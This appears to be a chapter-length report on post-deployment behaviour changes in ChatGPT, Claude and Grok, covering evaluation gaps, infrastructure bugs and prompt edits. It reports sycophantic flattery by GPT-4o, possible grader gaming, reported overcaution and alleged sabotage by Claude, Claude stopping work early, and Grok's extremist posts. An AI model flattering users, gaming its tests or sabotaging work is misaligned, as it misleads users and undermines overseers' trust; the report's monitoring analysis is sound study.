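An A/B test splits users between two versions, as a canary release does. OpenAI compared the versions using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. All of these can favour a flattering model. If the model calls a user's business plan brilliant, the user may give the answer a thumbs-up within seconds and lose money on the plan a year later. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

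Return visits are also ambiguous, because people come back to useful tools but may also come back to ones they depend on too much. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more, but it means a rise in daily use isn't good evidence that users are better off.

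The A/B test was also not fully independent of the model's training. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to that training, and the model then did well on a test that counted the same kinds of ratings. OpenAI had also tried several candidates on users, who liked HH best. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, picking the most popular would tend to pick the most flattering.

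Averages also hide rare harms. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 100,000, that would be 70 people. If the new version badly harmed all 70 and they went from satisfied to dissatisfied, the group's approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. A tiny increase in approval among everyone else would offset that drop.

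A similar explanation accounts for why testers were content but users were angry after the release. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may have been a minority, and most people may well have liked HH. Even so, HH was a failure because it broke OpenAI's own rules and could mislead people who trusted it.

### The suspected cause in training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

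The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 0.4 points:

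| Changes included | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Any one | 0.6 |
| Any two | 0.2 |
| All three | −0.2 |

A team that tested each change separately would find that the candid answer always scored higher than the flattering one, yet the changes together reward flattery. This interaction may explain how the model became sycophantic, but it doesn't explain why the checks missed the problem, because OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch.

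The evidence for this cause is fairly weak. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without the feedback signal, which would test the explanation directly. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler version, that the company had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

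It is also unclear how new the feedback signal was. Willison (2025), in a blog entry on OpenAI's second account, was surprised that the company seemed to be using thumbs-up data this way for the first time after collecting it for years. But OpenAI, in its first account, described such ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. The April change may have used the data in a new way or only given it more weight.

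### Overruling the testers

In OpenAI's second account, the warning was vague. Sycophancy was not an explicit item in the hands-on testing, some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. According to a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, the team said that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

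OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and the testers' subjective objection. It launched the update because users had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was putting the test results ahead of the testers' judgement.

The good numbers should have done little to offset this objection, because they measured other things. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault in its manner, such as flattery, and testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 24%. Suppose also that 90% of sound updates and 95% of faulty ones do well in A/B tests. A good A/B result then moves the chance from 24% to 25%, so although it is evidence that users like the model, it gives almost no reason to think the testers are wrong.

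On the same assumptions, about three objections in four would be mistaken, which is the main argument against a veto. The harm from those mistakes depends on how often the company releases updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a veto would delay a sound update roughly once every two years. If testers objected to half of all sound updates, a veto would delay more than two a year, and an objection would raise the estimated chance of a fault only from 5% to 6%.

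Nobody outside OpenAI knows which case is closer to the truth, because neither account gives the testers' track record. The public knows about this objection because it turned out to be right. GG reached users in March with the same fault, so either nobody objected to it or an objection failed to stop it. Testers may also dislike any change from the style they are used to. When GPT-5, which flattered users less, replaced GPT-4o, some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. A veto based on feel alone might have blocked that improvement, and it would leave developers with no clear idea of what to fix.

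A better rule would probably be to pause the release for a few days when testers object, while the team turns the objection into a test. The testers would write down what bothered them, and the team would write perhaps 200 prompts likely to provoke it and grade both versions' answers. If 10% of the old version's answers and 25% of the new version's were sycophantic, the difference would be about four standard errors, so nobody would need to rely on instinct. If the test found nothing and the testers still objected, a named person could decide whether to release the update and record the reasons.

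OpenAI expected this to be a fairly subtle update, so it had little to lose by waiting a few days. If the team did name sycophancy before the launch, releasing the update without testing for it was a poor decision, even given what OpenAI knew at the time. If the team only felt that something was slightly off, the decision is easier to understand, though OpenAI still had little to lose by waiting.

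### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative or A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let users opt in to early testing and announce small updates more fully.

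The sycophancy tests appeared within about three months. The GPT-5 report gives scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. This roughly agrees with the fixed messages, on which the main GPT-5 model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o.

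OpenAI reported only the relative fall in sycophancy on real traffic, so readers can't tell how many sycophantic answers remained. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the test results, they may partly reflect the model learning to score well with that grader, much as HH had learned to earn thumbs up.

OpenAI later announced a smaller update that made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A user who quoted the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before. The test results and the complaint could both be accurate if the tests didn't count stock compliments as sycophancy.

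A new test for one behaviour still leaves its neighbours unmeasured. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* predicted that targeting particular misbehaviours would not work in the long term, and OpenAI's next set of results gives that view some support. In October 2025 the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Neither test had existed when OpenAI launched the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model. Run on that version afterwards, they gave these shares of acceptable answers:

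| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores are a poor guide to ordinary conversations and probably make the improvement look larger than it was. Even so, a model family that OpenAI had trained to be less sycophantic was still failing many of the hardest conversations with vulnerable people, which no release test had covered.

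In April 2025 OpenAI looked mainly at whether users in its A/B tests liked the model. By 2026 it was also checking those tests for harm. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that 96.3% of the model's answers in simulated conversations about emotional reliance were acceptable, down from 99.5% for the previous model. The fall was not statistically significant, but OpenAI also reviewed safety in its A/B tests. It found no increase in undesirable answers there and said it would keep investigating the mismatch between the simulated and A/B results after launch.

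Sycophancy has become harder to track. The GPT-5.5 Instant report has no section on it, and the safety, health and alignment sections of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have no heading for it. OpenAI may still run the test internally, or count flattery under emotional reliance, but without a continuing series of published scores, outsiders can't tell whether the low scores of August 2025 have lasted. Independent tests can fill some of the gap. After the April incident, researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford introduced a benchmark called Elephant and found sycophancy in every model they tested, according to VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement*.

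OpenAI has kept its promise about small updates at least some of the time. In October 2026 it published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an incremental update, and the report included several mental health tests. *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December, describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, deliberate attempts to expose faults, and replays of realistic use before release.

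The promise to let qualitative warnings block a launch is the hardest to check, because published test scores don't show who objected or what happened next. The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

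## Claude in 2025 and 2026: faults outside the model's weights

Anthropic has twice had to explain a decline in Claude's performance that, unlike OpenAI's flattering update, did not involve a change to the model's weights. In August and September 2025, the faults were in the servers that run the model, so even customers who had pinned a version could get worse answers. In March and April 2026, they were in Claude Code, a program that lets Claude read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Both times, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's own tests detected it.

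### Three server bugs in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) and sells access through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs in this infrastructure.

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

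The routing was also "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 1,000 people each sent 20 requests in that hour. Random misrouting at 16% would give everyone about three misrouted requests, whereas perfectly sticky routing would misroute all 20 requests for 160 people and none for the other 840. Users therefore gave conflicting reports, and many on both sides were right. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting was much rarer on the other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

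The second bug was a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, deployed on 25 August, that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU. It had a long history:

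1. Claude computes the probabilities of possible next tokens as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler may convert some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two probabilities of 43.96% and 44.00%, for example, both round to 43.95% in the 16-bit format, so one step sees a tie where another sees a winner. Because the steps disagreed about which token was the most probable, that token sometimes vanished from the list. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
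2. In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the disagreement, and took out the workaround as no longer needed.
3. The workaround had been hiding another bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate search, which was supposed to make mistakes only among very improbable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

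If the candidate tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% and the bug drops the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%, so the model can't choose the token it should choose 90% of the time. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5, suspected it on Opus 3 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change on all three. It then switched to an exact search.

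Anthropic had noticed part of the problem early. Willison (2025) quoted a notice that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests between 25 and 28 August, for 56.5 hours in all, because of a rollout of the software that runs the model. The dates match those of the corrupted tokens. If the same bug caused both, it remained in Sonnet 4 for five days after Anthropic had fixed it in Opus 4.1.

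In *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's status page, an entry dated 9 September marks the routing bug as resolved. But according to the postmortem, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI until 16 September, and Bedrock still did not have it after that. A customer who recorded a new baseline on 10 September may therefore have included some misrouted answers.

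### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a second wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect developers who called the models directly.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately on 4 March, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, but most kept the new setting, and many then complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the change the wrong tradeoff.

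The second fault was a bug in a cost-saving measure. Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every request, and Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy so that they don't have to process the old part again. The servers discard the copy after a period of inactivity, which makes resuming an old session slow and expensive. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. Ten turns after the break, Claude could still see which files it had edited but not why. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost the reasoning for the current task too. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which probably explains why some people reached their usage limits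 early.

The third was an edit to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic released it on 16 April with an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation or its margin of error. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

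| Fault | Introduced | Symptom | Detection | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025; much worse from 29 August | Poor answers, often for a whole conversation | User reports from early August; investigation from late August | New routing on 4 September; Anthropic's platforms and Vertex AI complete by 16 September |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters, broken code | The same investigation | Rollback on 2 September |
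| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Most probable token sometimes missing | Seen first on Haiku 3.5, then in user reports about Opus 3 | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | Claude seemed less intelligent | User complaints soon afterwards | Reversed on 7 April |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choice of tools | User reports; over a week to find the cause | New version on 10 April |
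| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | Worse coding | Line-by-line tests of the prompt | Reversed on 20 April |

### How an average hides a local fault

If a fault affects a share $s$ of requests and lowers their score by $d$ points, the overall score falls by

$$\Delta = s \times d$$

Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so this example assumes a normal success rate of 90% and a rate 20 points lower for misrouted requests. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average success rate by 0.16 points, to 89.84%, and misrouting 16% would lower it by 3.2 points, to 86.8%. The table gives the number of independent answers a team would need from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level.

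| What the team compares | Loss | Answers needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after 5 August | 0.16 points | about 556,000 |
| All traffic before and during the worst hour | 3.2 points | about 1,570 |
| Correctly routed and misrouted requests | 20 points | about 59 |

An ordinary evaluation in early August would almost certainly have missed the routing fault. Of 500 test prompts sent through the live service, about four would have gone to the wrong servers, causing less than one extra wrong answer.

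### Monitoring by slice

The last row of the table shows the value of slicing, which means scoring parts of the traffic separately. The team needs only 59 answers from each kind of server, but it has to record which server handled each request. Different faults call for different slices:

| Fault | Useful slice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Server configuration | Short requests on long-context servers and on ordinary ones |
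| Corrupted tokens | Chip type | Rate of unexpected characters on TPUs and on other chips |
| Compiler bug | Chip type, model and batch size | Answers to the same prompts in each combination |
| Lower default effort | Effort setting | Similar tasks at medium and high effort |
| Deleted reasoning | Session history | Sessions with and without a break of more than an hour |
| Word limits | System prompt version | The same tasks with and without the limits |

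Slices can mislead when they contain different kinds of work. People who leave a session and come back may have longer and harder tasks, so their sessions may go worse even without a bug. The remedy is to compare the change in each slice. Suppose 5% of sessions include a long break, and the success rates are these:

| Sessions | Before 26 March | After 26 March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long break | 90% | 90% | 0 |
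| Long break | 86% | 71% | −15 points |
| All | 89.8% | 89.05% | −0.75 points |

Comparing the two kinds of session after 26 March would show a gap of 19 points, 4 of which existed before that date. Measuring the change within each kind of session gives the correct figure, 15. This method would also work despite the lower effort setting, which was in force before and after 26 March, as long as the mix of settings stayed about the same.

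More slices also mean more false alarms. Three chip types, five models and three platforms make up to 45 combinations, and with Bonferroni's correction for that many tests, detecting the 20-point loss takes about 126 answers per group instead of 59, which is still a small number. It is harder to know which slices to record, since few engineers would have thought of "sessions resumed after an hour" before this bug. It therefore makes sense to log many properties of each request and use later complaints to choose the slices.

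### Why the usual checks missed them

Before releases in 2025, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and deployed to a small canary group first. None of this caught the three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It may correct a wrong token in the middle of a calculation and still reach the right answer, so a test that marks only the final answer records no failure. Such a test can miss a stray Thai word that a person reading the text would notice immediately.

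Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A canary is even noisier because it compares smaller samples. It also tests only what the team thinks of as a release. The load balancing change of 29 August was routine and did not alter the model, and when complaints jumped that day, nobody immediately connected the two. A graph of complaints over time with every infrastructure change marked on it might have suggested the link.

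The faults overlapped, which made them harder to diagnose. If an engineer fixes one of two faults and complaints continue, the fix appears to have failed. From late August until 2 September 2025, all three bugs were live, with different symptoms on different models. From 26 March to 7 April 2026, Claude Code had both the lower default effort and the reasoning bug.

In 2025, privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. This is a drawback of a good policy, but software can count foreign characters or syntax errors without showing anyone the text. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

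The main problem in 2026 was that Anthropic's staff used a slightly different product from its customers. The reasoning bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by employees. It appeared only after an hour's break, so a test lasting a few minutes would not trigger it. An experiment running only inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce, as did an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning. That change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

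The lower effort setting is a different kind of failure, because Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort was slightly worse and chose it for the speed. If medium effort was fine for small edits but poor for difficult engineering, an average over all tasks may have hidden how much worse the results were for the users who minded most.

### An audit from users' own logs

While Anthropic was investigating, some users produced their own evidence. Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer, including every file Claude reads or edits. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. The full version, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior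 Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April.

| Measure | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures are worth logging because they need no grader, they take no extra work to collect, and an agent that edits files without reading them is more likely to break something.

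The postmortem supports the audit's general conclusion. Claude Code did get worse for some users in March, partly because it reasoned less, and the symptoms users described were real. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) also concluded that the complaints rested on real problems. The reasoning bug could also have contributed to the rise in interruptions to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the audit's last week of data. The word limits came two weeks after the data end, so they cannot explain any of the audit's findings.

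The timing fits the postmortem less well. Files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change in the postmortem. The audit estimated that Claude's thinking fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, and then only to about 600 after 12 March. The changes in the postmortem therefore can't explain most of the measured decline.

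Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, suggested a possible cause. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think. The date fits, and Cherny did not dispute that thinking had become shorter. Anthropic's position was that adaptive thinking generally works better. In another comment, about five conversations a user had sent in, Cherny wrote that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, even though the effort setting was high, and that the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five conversations that a user picked because they went wrong can't show how common this was, and turning adaptive thinking off helped one user in the discussion but not another. Still, adaptive thinking is a plausible fourth cause, and the postmortem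 doesn't list it.

The audit blamed a different cause, finding that the decline coincided with a change, made between 5 and 12 March, that removed Claude's reasoning from the logs. According to Cherny, that change only hid the reasoning from the user and did not affect how much Claude reasoned. The audit's claim that thinking was rationed when the servers were busy is also weak. After the change, estimated thinking was longer during working hours than in the evening and at night, and the most striking hourly figure was based on only 13 blocks of reasoning. Anthropic has said that it never reduces quality because of demand.

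Several of the most quoted numbers can't bear much weight:

- The audit used a script that caught Claude trying to stop work early or avoid responsibility. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik had written the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that no script was running. Searching the old logs for the same phrases would settle this.
- The categories listed for those 173 events add up to 149, and the daily counts add up to 176. Claude wrote the report, and these totals suggest that nobody fully checked it.
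- Requests rose 80-fold from February to March, but Vanik had meanwhile gone from between one and three simultaneous sessions to more than five or ten, across ten projects.
- The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and more than 14,000 in each of the later ones. Files read per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks, both of which the audit counts as good, so the ratio evidently depends a lot on the work.

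The audit's data therefore can't separate a behaviour change from input drift. A stronger version would have rerun a few stored tasks every week from the same starting files, and recorded the Claude Code version, effort setting and length of any break. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also notes that the postmortem does not verify every claim in the audit. The article reports another complaint, covered in neither document, that Claude Code was handing subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, which only the detailed logs revealed. A team that runs Claude Code unattended should therefore record which model did each piece of work.

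### The promises of 2025 and the failures of 2026

After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live servers, and better tools for investigating user reports. The 2026 faults were in another layer. A test that calls the model directly can't detect a bug in the program that assembles the conversation, however often it runs. But Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that its servers were working properly, which may be a benefit of the earlier work.

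Anthropic's record on the other two promises is poorer. Both postmortems describe user reports that were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and evaluations that did not reproduce the problem. The tests used for the word limits in April were still too narrow to show the loss, seven months after Anthropic had promised more sensitive ones.

The second set of promises is more specific. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt. It also promised a trial period and gradual rollout for changes that might reduce intelligence. The broad tests would probably have caught the word limits, since similar tests did catch them. Using the public version is less certain to help with a bug like the one that deleted reasoning, because another change suppressed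 that bug in most sessions of the public version too. A test that simulates an hour passing and then checks which reasoning remains would take little effort and be more reliable.

Better code review may also help. When Anthropic gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug and Opus 4.6 did not. However, this test covered only one bug, and the engineers already knew the code contained it.

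InfoQ reports that after Anthropic announced the reversal, one user found that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which differs from the word limits, so Anthropic may have removed the limits and left other instructions in place. A published history of the system prompt would help anyone who relies on such a product.

### Other incidents up to November 2026

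Some routing faults are easy to detect. In January 2026 a mismatch between server settings sent too much traffic to some of the machines running Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) puts the disruption at about two hours in total, whereas the misrouting of 2025 lasted a month. The overloaded servers returned errors, which ordinary monitoring counts, while the misrouted requests had returned normal-looking answers. The word "degraded" on a status page does not show which kind of fault occurred. For example, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, concerns errors, not the quality of answers.

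Later in January, a fault reduced the quality of Claude Code. Thariq, another member of its team, said that Anthropic had introduced the fault on the 26th and rolled it back on the 28th. He was replying to a discussion of an independent tracker that ran 50 coding tasks a day. In the same discussion, a co-author of the SWE-bench coding test objected that 50 tasks run once a day were too few, and recommended 300 tasks run five or ten times. The tracker's own thresholds, reported in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, support the objection. To be significant, a change has to reach about 13.8 points with 50 tasks, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400. At 50 tasks a day, a 3-point fall therefore takes most of a month to detect, but the word limits of April were in force for only four days.

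In June 2026, for the first two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately changed the model's answers by applying hidden safeguards to some research on language models. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026) describes these as prompts and steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic apologised on 10 June and replaced the hidden safeguards with visible notices. A researcher who tested Fable 5 in those two days would have recorded a weaker model than the later one, and nothing in the answers would have shown that safeguards were active.

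That episode made users more suspicious in late November, when several accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning projects. An Anthropic employee, Edwin Arbus, denied that the company had trained it to do so. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, reports that Anthropic attributed some cases to overcaution. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that the complaints covered a range of uses.

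The evidence for sabotage was much weaker than the evidence in Laurenzo's audit. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that a Gemini model had trained for 4,000, then had Gemini audit his other projects for sabotage. One project isn't enough to distinguish intent from ordinary mistakes, and an auditor told to look for sabotage is likely to find something that resembles it. Others pressed Claude until it confessed, which proves nothing because a model under pressure may admit to things it did not do. Huxiu reports that when Xinya Du corrected and reran one of the experiments, the gap shrank to 7% and was no longer statistically significant.

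## Changes in what a model will say or refuse: Grok's prompt edits and long-run refusal tracking

Three times in 2025, xAI had to explain why Grok, its chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, had begun saying or omitting things in ways the company disowned. Each time, xAI blamed changes to instructions or code, not the model's weights. Most policy drift is less visible than in these cases, and finding it takes repeated measurement, usually of refusals.

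### Three changes to Grok

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok then left such sources out of its answers. According to a user quoted by Latin Times, the instruction was in the part of the prompt that handles search results. VentureBeat reports that the edit was discovered through a user's screenshots. On 23 February, The Decoder (2025) reported the complaints and that the edit had been reversed. None of these reports gives the date the edit went live, so its duration is unknown.

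Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not asked anyone for confirmation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes him as saying that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompts. This overstates how well the system worked, since users had caught the edit and xAI had not. According to eWeek, Babuschkin said that code reviewers had missed the edit. The reports mention no new safeguard.

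On 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the edit was made at about 3:15 am Pacific time and directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, including, as Cheddar reports, the streaming service Max. xAI did not explain the change until the evening of 15 May, when it said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

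This time xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where, according to IT-Online, the public could comment on every change. It also promised to monitor Grok around the clock. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI would also add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI also updated code upstream of the bot. The next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

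xAI's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blames only the code update. It says that the update was active for 16 hours, which would be until about 3 pm on 8 July, and had nothing to do with the underlying model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds xAI's explanation that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones.

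Reversing the update did not undo all its effects. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompt again, instructing Grok to rely on its own analysis, and promised to keep monitoring the model. Willison (2025) links to the published edit.

### What outsiders could check

The February edit is the best documented because users read the instruction and Babuschkin confirmed it. The claims about the employee's motive and Musk's lack of involvement rely on Babuschkin's word.

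In May, outsiders could see Grok's answers and when they appeared, but xAI published neither the altered instruction nor the name of the person responsible. Some users got a purported copy of the instruction from Grok, but this is weak evidence because a language model can generate false text. xAI later published its prompts, but that did not show what the servers had been using on 14 May.

In its July explanation, xAI blamed several instructions, including one that began "You tell it like it is", but Willison could not find that text in the history of xAI's published prompts. The public copy was therefore incomplete, two months after xAI had promised to publish its prompts.

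Musk's explanation differed from the company's. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both accounts could be partly right, since the model may have learned to produce such text in training and the new instructions may have prompted it to do so. The problem's short duration suggests that the update was the trigger, but only xAI could test this by running the same model with and without the update.

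### Controlling a prompt like code

A system prompt is text, so a company can manage it with the tools it already uses for software. A version history would not have stopped any of the three incidents, but it should identify who made each edit. Three other controls could have done more:

| Control | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review that nobody can skip | Perhaps, but reviewers reportedly missed the edit | Probably | Only if reviewers noticed the outdated instructions |
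| Tests before release | Yes, with questions about who spreads misinformation | Yes, with almost any questions | Only with hostile conversations from X |
| Comparing approved text with served text | No, if the edit was in the approved copy | Yes | Yes, if it covered every instruction the code added |

The May edit would have been easy to catch in testing. If it affected one answer in ten, a test of 50 unrelated questions would have had a 99.5% chance of showing it (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But someone who can bypass review can probably also bypass tests in the same pipeline, so the check that compares approved and served text needs to run separately, under the control of different people.

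One way to do this is to have each server hash the instructions it is about to use and compare the result with a hash of the approved prompt. If the two differ, the server keeps the old instructions. The check has to cover the fully assembled instructions because code can add lines that appear in no prompt file, as xAI's July explanation implies. The hash has to leave out users' posts and search results, which change with every request. Willison also recommended that xAI update its public copy automatically whenever it deploys a prompt, since the manual process had failed.

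None of this helps when the company approves a bad instruction. The "politically incorrect" line was public, and Claude Code's word limits had passed weeks of testing. Chauvin and colleagues cite the Grok incidents as a reason to monitor endpoints from outside. But the May edit changed the prompt of the bot on X, so probes sent to xAI's developer service would probably have missed it.

### AI Watchman

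Outsiders can count refusals more easily than any other part of a model's policy. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to count them repeatedly. They chose 421 topics, most from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 known to be heavily censored in China, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. They used a fixed version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results.

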